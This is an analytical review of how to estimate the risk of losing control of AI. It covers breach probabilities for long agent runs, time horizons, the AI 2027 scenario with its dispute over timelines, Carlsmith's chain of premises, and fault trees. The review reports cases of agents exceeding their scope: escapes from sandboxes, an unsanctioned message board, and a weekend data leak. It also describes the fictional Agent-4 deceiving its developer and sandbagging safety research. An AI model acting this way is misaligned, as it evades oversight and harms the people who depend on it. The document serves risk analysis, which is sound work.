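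| Steps allowed | Chance of a breach, no safe stop | Chance of a breach with a 0.001 chance per step of a safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.1% |

The safe stop makes little difference to the risk over 100 steps but a large difference over 10,000. However, only a third of runs would reach step 1,000, and about one in 60,000 would reach step 10,000, so this agent would be no use for a long job. A stop that came mainly when the agent was about to do something dangerous would interrupt far less useful work. The safe stop also no longer caps the risk if people respond to each stop by telling the agent to carry on. Ten such runs in a row would bring the chance of at least one breach to 61%.

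Bouke rearranges the formula to find the largest budget that keeps the risk within a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, the agent in the example could have 725 steps, compared with 512 if it never stopped. The calculation only works if the chances don't change with the budget, and they may change, because an agent that believes it has ten attempts left may behave differently from one that believes it has a thousand.

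Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations, dated between January 2025 and September 2026, to see whether analysts could estimate these chances from published evidence. None of the evaluations reported everything the model needs. Only 26 recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 79 grouped agents that ran out of budget with agents that failed. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time, so analysts cannot simply combine per-attempt chances from different evaluations in the formula.

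The incident reports are more useful for explaining why safe stops are rare. In 13 of the 22 incidents, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. In six, it could not have completed the task within its permitted scope, so $s$ was zero and the run could end only in a stop, an escape or an exhausted budget. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. Counting only how runs ended would make that agent look more reluctant to stop than it was. The classification of tasks as impossible is uncertain, since two readers agreed on feasibility in only 55% of incidents. Nearly all their disagreements were about whether a report contained enough information to judge.

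### Whether the hazard stays constant

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a constant hazard might explain METR's measurements. On his reading, an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, so its success rate halves with every further stretch of the same length:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

If an agent's chance of failing were constant throughout a task, an analyst could work out the horizon at any success rate from the 50% horizon alone. The 80% horizon would be about a third of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A model with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

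Ord's hazard is the chance that the agent fails at its work. Such failures are usually harmless, so even a perfect fit would not show that breaches follow the same pattern. His reading of failures has some support, since METR observed in 2025 that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. If an agent nearly always gets each step right but one mistake ruins the job, long tasks will fail far more often than short ones.

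Records of real work fit Ord's constant-hazard model less well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under Ord's model, doubling the length should square the success rate, so the rate for the longer tasks would be only 21%. In March, the agents succeeded at 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which the model would predict only 5%.

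One explanation is that tasks differ. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose time horizon it estimated at around 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same hazard, nearly all of them would show mixed results. The longer tasks at OpenAI may also have been of a different kind, since agents there succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The comparison therefore counts against a single hazard for all work, but it can't rule out a roughly constant hazard within a single task.

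The same doubt applies to breaches, and it makes a large difference. Suppose 99 jobs in 100 are safe, and on the remaining one the agent has a 1% chance of a breach at each step. The average chance at the first step is 0.0001, as before. But over 10,000 steps, the chance of a breach is now 1% instead of 63%, and most of that risk falls in the first few hundred steps. Limiting the length of runs would achieve little here, so the company would do better to find the dangerous kind of job.

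There is some evidence that breaches do cluster in this way. In an OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents set up an unsanctioned message board. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. The ratio compares tasks, not steps, so part of the difference may arise because agents spent longer on tasks they could not solve. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed, from about zero at the three lowest settings to about 7% at the highest. A separate experiment found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs at low or maximum effort. Bouke suggests that the two results may be compatible, because the separate experiment used feasible tasks and blocked the prohibited tools.

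The chance of a breach can change within a run too. An agent may be harmless on Friday while its task is going well, then run into a missing file or a refused permission and spend Saturday looking for a way around it. An early mistake can also remain in the files it uses for later decisions. A constant $h$ would overstate the risk on Friday and understate it on Saturday.

It is no safer to assume that agents are independent of each other. If each of 100 independent agents has a 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. But agents often run on the same model, with the same tools and the same badly configured server. Bouke notes that without independence, an analyst can only say that the chance of at least one breach lies between the chance for one agent and that chance multiplied by the number of agents, which here is between 1% and 100%. The 1% estimate for each agent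 may also be wrong if the agents share what they find.

### Short horizons as a safety argument

Horizons have also supported what specialists call an inability argument. If a scenario requires weeks of skilled work and a model can't reliably complete an afternoon's worth, the model probably can't carry the scenario out. METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. According to miclchen's informal literature review, *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the assessment relied mainly on inability. The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes, which METR judged well below what it would need to automate AI research or to survive on its own outside its developer's control.

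The argument was attractive because it did not depend on the model's intentions, so nobody had to show that the model was honest or that monitors would catch it. But it holds only while the gap is wide. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, came out roughly three months later. Faisal relays a figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is about 15 times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That may still be too short for some scenarios, but it leaves much less room for error.

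The error can be large. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but the top of its confidence interval is 66. A cautious analyst arguing that the model was incapable of something would have to use the higher figure. Even that would be too low if testers failed to get the model's best work out of it.

A 50% success rate is also the wrong threshold when an agent can try many times and failed attempts go unnoticed, because one success in 20 might be enough. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes, Ord's formula gives a 5% chance of success on tasks of about 11 and a half hours. METR's curve, with $\beta$ set to 1, gives the same chance on tasks of about 51 hours. The two curves agree at 50% but differ by a factor of more than four at 5%. Few tasks are available at that level to test which curve is more accurate.

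Some critics think that time horizons overstate what agents can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to estimate that agents are 80% reliable on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for vague requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and somebody who knows it well may be much faster. The rest is probably because real work is much messier than a test with a clear right answer. Evading supervision for weeks would be messy too, as miclchen points out, so the argument that agents are unable to do it may hold for longer than METR's figures alone suggest.

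This defence covers only scenarios that require sustained skill. A model with a horizon of a few minutes could have caused the billing agent's leak. Longer horizons made the leak more likely because they led the company to leave the agent alone for a weekend, when nobody would notice a short, easy mistake.

### What task length leaves out

A time horizon measures a model's abilities rather than its tendencies, and a model that will try any route to a goal may even score better than one that stops to ask. In Bouke's terms, a longer horizon is likely to lead companies to allow more steps, but it doesn't give a value for $a$, the chance that the agent attempts something outside its scope.

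An agent's access can matter more than the length of its task. If an agent attempts something outside its scope once in 1,000 steps, and its environment lets one attempt in ten succeed, the chance of an escape is 0.0001 per step, or 63% over 10,000 steps. If the company tightens permissions so that only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance over 10,000 steps falls to 1%, the same as for a run of 100 steps under the old permissions. Open internet access from environments that were supposed to be isolated played a part in 19 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, so tightening permissions may often be easier than shortening tasks.

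Supervision is harder to fit into Bouke's model. A monitor lowers the chance of an escape only if it stops the run, so the engineers' plan to read a summary on Monday has no effect on the result. The calculation also ends at the first escape, so it ignores how long the harm continues. If an alert had reached one of the engineers on Saturday night, just after the agent made the folder public, the calculated probability of a breach would have been the same, but the engineer could have closed the folder before the stranger found it on Sunday.

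## Dated narrative scenarios and the forecasts behind them

A dated narrative puts the events of a scenario on a calendar, so that readers can see whether people would have time to notice a problem and respond before the next one. Bouke's formula counts an agent's steps and does not date them. The best-known dated narrative is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research and, in one of two endings, permanently loses control of its models, which is loss of control in the strictest sense. Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI employee who now works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

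### How the authors built the scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, from the months up to mid-2025 until they reached an ending. Then they threw it away and started again. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They warn that their forecasts are much less reliable from 2027, when AI speeds up AI research in the story.

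Separate forecasts, including one of computing power, support the narrative. The timelines forecast estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. The takeoff forecast estimates how quickly more capable systems follow. For each stage, it estimates how long people would need without AI's help, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. If a stage would take people four years and research ran ten times as fast throughout, it would take about five months. In the narrative, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and a system far better than people at every cognitive task arrives in December. The narrative treats progress up to five times faster or slower than this during 2027 as plausible.

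The forecast of AI goals is much less quantitative. It describes the goals an advanced model might end up with and why, and states that researchers have reached no consensus on this. The scenario uses one hypothesis because the story needed one.

They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a developing crisis. They found that the exercises forced them to be more concrete. An exercise can also expose a gap that a lone writer would miss. For example, someone playing a company's chief executive has to decide whether to shut a model down, and someone playing a rival can take advantage of the delay. But the exercises can't show how often a real board would choose to continue, because the players risk nothing and the organisers decide what the AI can do.

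AI 2027 has two endings. The authors first wrote the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain keeps using a model that its safety team suspects of working against the company. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending from the same starting point to show how people might stay in control. They don't recommend either as a plan.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was closer to the authors' mode, the single most likely year, than to their medians, though readers often took it as their central estimate. The medians, the dates by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, were later. The median is later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. If the chance of arrival is 20% in 2027 and 10% in each of the following eight years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median falls in 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors wanted the story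 to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and accepts that a vaguer account would have been more likely to come true.

### How oversight weakens in the story

The story's models are called Agent-1 to Agent-5. By early 2027, OpenBrain uses them mainly for its own research.

| Date in the story | How oversight weakens | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for internal use, and few outsiders know what it can do. | Judgement about the company's incentives |
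| March 2027 | Agent-3 reasons in a form that people cannot read. | Judgement about which training methods will be worth their cost |
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3 take over the coding. | Forecasts of timelines and computing power |
| April 2027 | People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so Agent-2 helps to monitor it. | Forecast for the speed, judgement for the monitoring |
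| April 2027 | Honesty tests work only on questions whose answers researchers can check. | Judgement, with some support from experiments on current models |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and Agent-3 struggles to supervise it. | Takeoff forecast |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 secretly works against the company. | Judgement, based on the forecast of AI goals |
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. | Judgement about politics |

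The forecasts mostly concern what the models can do, while the steps in which people lose oversight of the models or decide to trust them are based mostly on judgement. The most important step may be the one in which models stop reasoning in readable text. Current models write much of their reasoning as text, which a person or another program can inspect. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected that by about April 2027 developers would find it worthwhile to let models pass themselves long lists of numbers instead. They say that if the first models to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story should be "importantly different and more optimistic".

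OpenBrain notices that something is wrong. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as though the model had been doing it badly on purpose. Tools that read a model's internal activity also indicate that Agent-4 is considering deception, but these tools raise false alarms. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4. Managers reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

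In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. The company makes quick fixes, Agent-4 helps design a successor loyal to itself, and by 2028 people can no longer regain control. In the slowdown ending, the company restricts Agent-4, confirms that it has been deceptive, and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Both endings follow the same warning, so better detection would not have been enough unless it produced evidence strong enough to change a vote.

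### Why the dates matter for oversight

The timeline sets the date when agents start producing work faster than people can review it. If a day of an agent's work takes three days to check, a company needs three reviewers for each agent to check everything. OpenBrain has 200,000 agents and can't hire 600,000 experts, so it uses an older model as the reviewer. If the superhuman coder arrived later, the company would have more time to develop better ways of checking. But reviewers can fall behind much earlier. The engineers at the billing company fell behind an ordinary coding agent in one weekend because they had gone home and weren't reviewing its work.

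The pace of progress also determines how long a warning remains useful. OpenBrain's safety team reports its evidence in September, the committee votes in October and Agent-5 is in use by November, so people have about two months to investigate one model before a more capable one replaces it. If events unfolded at 65% of the story's pace, they would have about three months.

AI can shorten that time by speeding up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, one week of work yields as much algorithmic progress as ten weeks would without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. At a multiplier of 50, almost six years' worth of algorithmic progress at the pace without AI would take place during a six-week investigation. Overall AI progress speeds up less, because AI 2027 attributes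 about half of it to growth in computing power, which AI doesn't accelerate in the story. At a multiplier of 10, overall progress is therefore about five times as fast.

A company could still pause, but it would lose ground to its rivals. In the story, DeepCent is close behind partly because Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2. How long a company can investigate therefore depends on both its lead and the speed of research, and a forecast of AI capabilities covers only the speed.

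### The dispute over the timelines forecast

The original timelines forecast relied heavily on METR's time horizons, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated that, if the doubling time kept shrinking, models might by March 2027 complete with 80% reliability tasks that would take a skilled person years.

The forum writer and computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to the curve behind this calculation. In its "superexponential" version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, then $n$ doublings take

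$$D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10D(1 - 0.9^n).$$

This total never exceeds $10D$, however many doublings remain. If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its current length. The example below shows how long a model would take to reach a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours).

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
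|---|---|---|
| One hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| One minute | 84 months | 42 months |

Starting from a time horizon 60 times shorter delays the result by about 30 months on the ordinary curve but by only about seven months on the superexponential one. The superexponential forecast depends much more on the assumed acceleration than on current models' capabilities, so new measurements of time horizons may hardly change it.

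One argument for acceleration is that later doublings may be easier, since somebody who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one. This does not justify the specific figure of 10%, or a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Even a sympathetic response, *The practical value of flawed models*, describes the curve as unjustified, and its author set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code.

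The AI 2027 team released an updated model in June 2025, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied. The team replied that theirs was the least bad timelines model available and that publishing it let others criticise and improve it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the disagreement is about how closely such a model has to match past data, and that titotal's standard is sometimes too strict. These are fair reasons to publish a rough model but weaker reasons to rely on its dates, especially for a decision that would do serious harm if the dates were wrong.

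In August 2026, the AI Futures Project conceded much of this criticism, writing that its reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It said that it was unclear what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would, and that disagreements about the curve could lead to vastly different predictions. The project now also bases its forecasts on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how much faster software engineers work with AI.

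In the simplest version of the uplift method, the excess of uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that engineers currently work twice as fast with AI (an uplift of 2), that the excess doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when uplift reaches 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. If current uplift is instead 1.04, close to Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. If it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April 2026 survey, the date is September 2027.

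Unlike the superexponential curve, this method depends heavily on current measurements, but those measurements are poor. The lowest uplift figure comes from a METR study that probably underestimated it, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The highest comes from employees' own impressions of their company's product. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence, but the agreement is limited evidence because the same people chose the inputs for every method. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased.

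An earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra shows how much can depend on one input. In a passage quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalls that Cotra predicted AI spending and the price of computing quite accurately. But she assumed, mainly on the basis of one paper, that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and he puts the real figure at about 200%. He says this error, together with a few smaller ones in the same direction, made the whole estimate wrong.

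### Grading the scenario against events

*AI 2027* includes enough numbers for readers to check it against events. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by comparing how fast each measure moved in the scenario and in reality. It estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
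|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. The authors averaged this way because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they didn't want these to dominate. A simple average of the 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. Progress on time horizons was slightly faster than on a central path from the original model, but only 66% as fast as on the graph the authors had published, which contained an error.

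Other forecasters also overestimated scores on the coding test and underestimated revenue. In a 2025 survey covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% by December, but it was 81%. Their estimate of AI companies' combined revenue was about half the actual figure.

A pace score can also be used to adjust the scenario's dates. The story came out in April 2025, 32 months before its date for superintelligence. At 65% of the pace, those 32 months become 49, which moves superintelligence to May 2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, which moved the end of the takeoff to mid-2030. This adjustment assumes that AI follows the story's path at a different speed. That is reasonable for revenue but doubtful for the story's events in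 2027, which depend on AI speeding up its own development.

The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in spring 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave METR's measurements of faster progress as one reason. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months if the doubling time stayed constant.

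By August, the project estimated that reality had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the improvement may come from the authors dropping older predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had turned out badly. They also counted two clear misses. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which had apparently not happened, and one survey showed no increase in AI's prominence among the public's concerns.

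The August forecasts are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This avoids predicting politics, but it makes the forecasts harder to check. If governments slowed AI development in 2027 and no automated coder appeared by 2030, the forecasts could still have been right about what was technically possible. The project's next major scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo explained in an interview that it is a proposal, not a prediction (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

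### A panel with much later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates than the AI Futures Project. Its panel of experts, surveyed in April and May, gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of forecasters with outstanding records. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of the 80% chance by 2100.

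The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is far more demanding than the one for an automated coder, which only needs to replace software engineers at an AI company. An automated coder might still be worse than a good lawyer at negotiating a settlement.

If the AI Futures Project is right about what follows automated coding, the different definitions explain only a small part of the gap. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after the full automation of coding, and Lifland about two years after. Adding two years to Lifland's April median gives 2032, still about 18 years before the experts' date. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether automated coding would quickly lead to everything else. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest its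 median expert substantially underestimates progress. But such tests measure tasks with checkable answers, and the disagreement is also about the work left after those tasks are automated.

### Slow diffusion as a rival scenario

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published a rival view in April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to change the economy over decades. A better model has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work to use it. Faster AI research does not remove these delays, and the most safety-critical uses are likely to take longest. They therefore expect people to have time to develop controls, such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They also expect more human work to consist of supervising AI.

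The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Coding agents have spread quickly. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. But OpenAI's agents failed about two-thirds of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers both AI's soaring revenue and its continuing difficulty in running a business. High revenue shows that customers want the product, but it doesn't show that they have reorganised their work around it, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the wider economy.

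Their conclusion about control is harder to defend, because companies can loosen supervision much faster than they can reorganise. A hospital's software team may remove approval prompts in a week, while the hospital takes years to decide whether to use AI for diagnosis. The billing company took a single evening to give its agent a cloud login and leave it to work alone for a weekend. The most experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval about twice as often as new users did.

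Slow diffusion also offers the least protection inside AI companies, where *AI 2027* takes place. A developer can use a new model internally without waiting for a sale or a regulator. Anthropic, for example, was using Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. A model used only inside the company could speed up research a great deal while hospitals and banks changed very little.

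Other bottlenecks also slow AI research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress in March 2027 is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Experiments still need computing power, and coding is only part of research. If these bottlenecks are tighter than Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed, the supervisors would have more time than they do in the story, even with a superhuman coder.

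### What the pace of progress implies about oversight

A good pace score supports the parts of the story that depend on capability. If coding agents improve roughly on schedule, companies should expect the problem of reviewing them to arrive roughly on schedule too. The score says much less about whether the models will turn against their developers. Let $M$ be the claim that a model like Agent-4 would secretly work against its developer, and $E$ the observation that progress on the measures the authors graded, taken together, ran at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. Bayes' rule gives

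$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}.$$

The last fraction compares the probability of the observed progress if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. Coding agents would probably improve, and customers would probably pay for them, either way, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The forecasts' success might make readers somewhat more confident in the authors' judgement generally, but extending a revenue trend is a different skill from predicting a future model's goals.

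Few of the 2025 predictions could test the claim. The authors had written that OpenBrain could train a model to follow written principles but could not verify that it had absorbed them. When they graded this prediction in February 2026, they noted that it had been easy to make because it was already true at publication. A reader of the grading commented more generally that although researchers can score benchmarks and revenue, nobody can yet score whether a model is aligned.

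Some of the other results bear on oversight, with mixed implications. In the story, OpenBrain has protected itself against criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026, but the authors judged in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against AI agents, which makes the real situation worse than the story. The lack of a Chinese national project removes one source of pressure on the committee, but the leading US companies are closer together than in the story, which could put similar pressure on a company that wanted to pause. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from January 2026, starts with a four-way race.

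The weak result on public concern may also matter more than its place in the grading suggests. In the story, the committee gains its government members after a whistleblower's leak causes a public backlash, and by then a fifth of Americans consider AI the country's most important problem. If the public paid less attention, there might be no such committee, and the company would decide alone. That could still turn out well if its managers took the warning seriously, but *AI 2027* has no ending in which they decide without outside pressure.

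Several of the story's judgements will be testable before anybody knows whether a superintelligent model would be hostile. By spring 2027, observers should be able to see whether the leading developers have moved to models whose reasoning people can't read. Companies could also publish how many hours their reviewers spend on each day of an agent's work, and how often managers keep using a model after their own safety team has asked them to stop.

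## Estimates built from chains of probabilities

A dated narrative follows one path to an outcome and leaves readers to judge how likely the whole path is. Analysts who want a number can cut the path into steps, estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps,

$$P(A, B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B),$$

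where the vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact, so any error comes from the estimates or from the choice of steps. For loss of control, both are mostly matters of judgement.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He used a chain of this kind to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070, which is loss of control in the strictest sense. He considered what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from power over people.

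| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
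| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

Human oversight matters most in the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith gives the fourth a 35% chance of being false, largely because he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings and companies to have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes. He is less hopeful about what follows if they happen anyway. By his figures, if the first four premises are true, the chance of catastrophe is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. The low total therefore depends heavily on people stopping the process early.

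Small changes to the inputs change the total substantially. If each estimate rises by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, the result is 13%. If each falls by ten points, it is 1.6%. Two people who differ by ten points on every premise could therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of two or more. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

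In May 2022, he added a note putting his estimate above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. The changes could have been small, since raising the probability of every premise by seven percentage points, with the same cap, would bring the total to 10%.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

In April 2021, Carlsmith shared a draft in a forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. Rob Bensinger replied that an estimate of 5% meant being 95% confident that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident to him. He suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which an analyst makes a claim look improbable by dividing it into many stages. Carlsmith discusses three ways this could happen.

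People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. An analyst who never gives a step more than 90% will give a six-step argument at most a 53% chance and a twelve-step argument at most 28%, even if every step is practically certain.

People may also estimate the later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that a catastrophe requires three failures. Each failure has a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Considered separately, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5%. But the first failure is strong evidence that control is hard, so the chance of the second should rise to 82%, and after both, the chance of the third should rise to 89%. The correct answer is 36.5%, almost three times as high. Multiplying gives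 this answer only if the analyst revises the later estimates correctly, which few people could do in their heads.

The third problem is that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, a company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if it did not find the system attractive to deploy. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound for this reason and would add one or two percentage points. In the forum discussion he was less definite, and wrote only that he did not think the two main exceptions made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

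His main reply is that a short argument can make it harder to see how many things have to go wrong. In an appendix he reduces the chain to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence that the length of the chain did not distort the estimate, because he had already settled on the longer version and deliberately kept the two consistent. A better test would be to give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

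One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* defended the method by drawing on experience of forecasting world events, where people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Asking what must happen for a border clash to become a war usually lowers the estimate, and rightly so. The same commenter said that listing many routes to an outcome can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the outcome seem almost inevitable.

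The estimate also depends on which outcome the chain describes. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report objected that it lists what must go wrong to cause a catastrophe, when it could have listed what must go right to make the world safe. If safety requires five things and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of failure is 41%. In this version, an analyst who is reluctant to go above 90% would overestimate the risk. Which description is better depends on whether humanity will stay in control unless several things go wrong, or lose it unless several things go right, and that is not a mathematical question. Bensinger and Carlsmith seem to disagree about this more than about any single premise.

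Another commenter doubted that anyone had ever gained much insight from a six-step argument with a probability on each step. Carlsmith answered that he had the humbler aim of letting people say where they disagree. The chain does achieve that, since someone who puts the third premise at 80% and accepts the rest gets 10%, and can then argue with Carlsmith about whether testing would expose dangerous systems before anyone deployed them.

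### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

Carlsmith's chain has only one route to the outcome. Safety engineers use diagrams that allow several. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur. At an OR gate, one is enough. If the causes are independent,

$$P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m, \qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_m).$$

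Suppose that each weekend there is a 2% chance that a failing test leads the billing agent to try to copy customer records into a public folder, and a 1% chance that an instruction an attacker has hidden in a file leads it to do so. An OR gate combines these into a 3.0% chance of an attempt. An AND gate represents the second condition, that the cloud settings must allow public folders for the attempt to succeed. The billing company's settings always allowed them, so the chance of success was also 3.0%. A rule that blocked nine attempts in ten would have reduced it to 0.3%.

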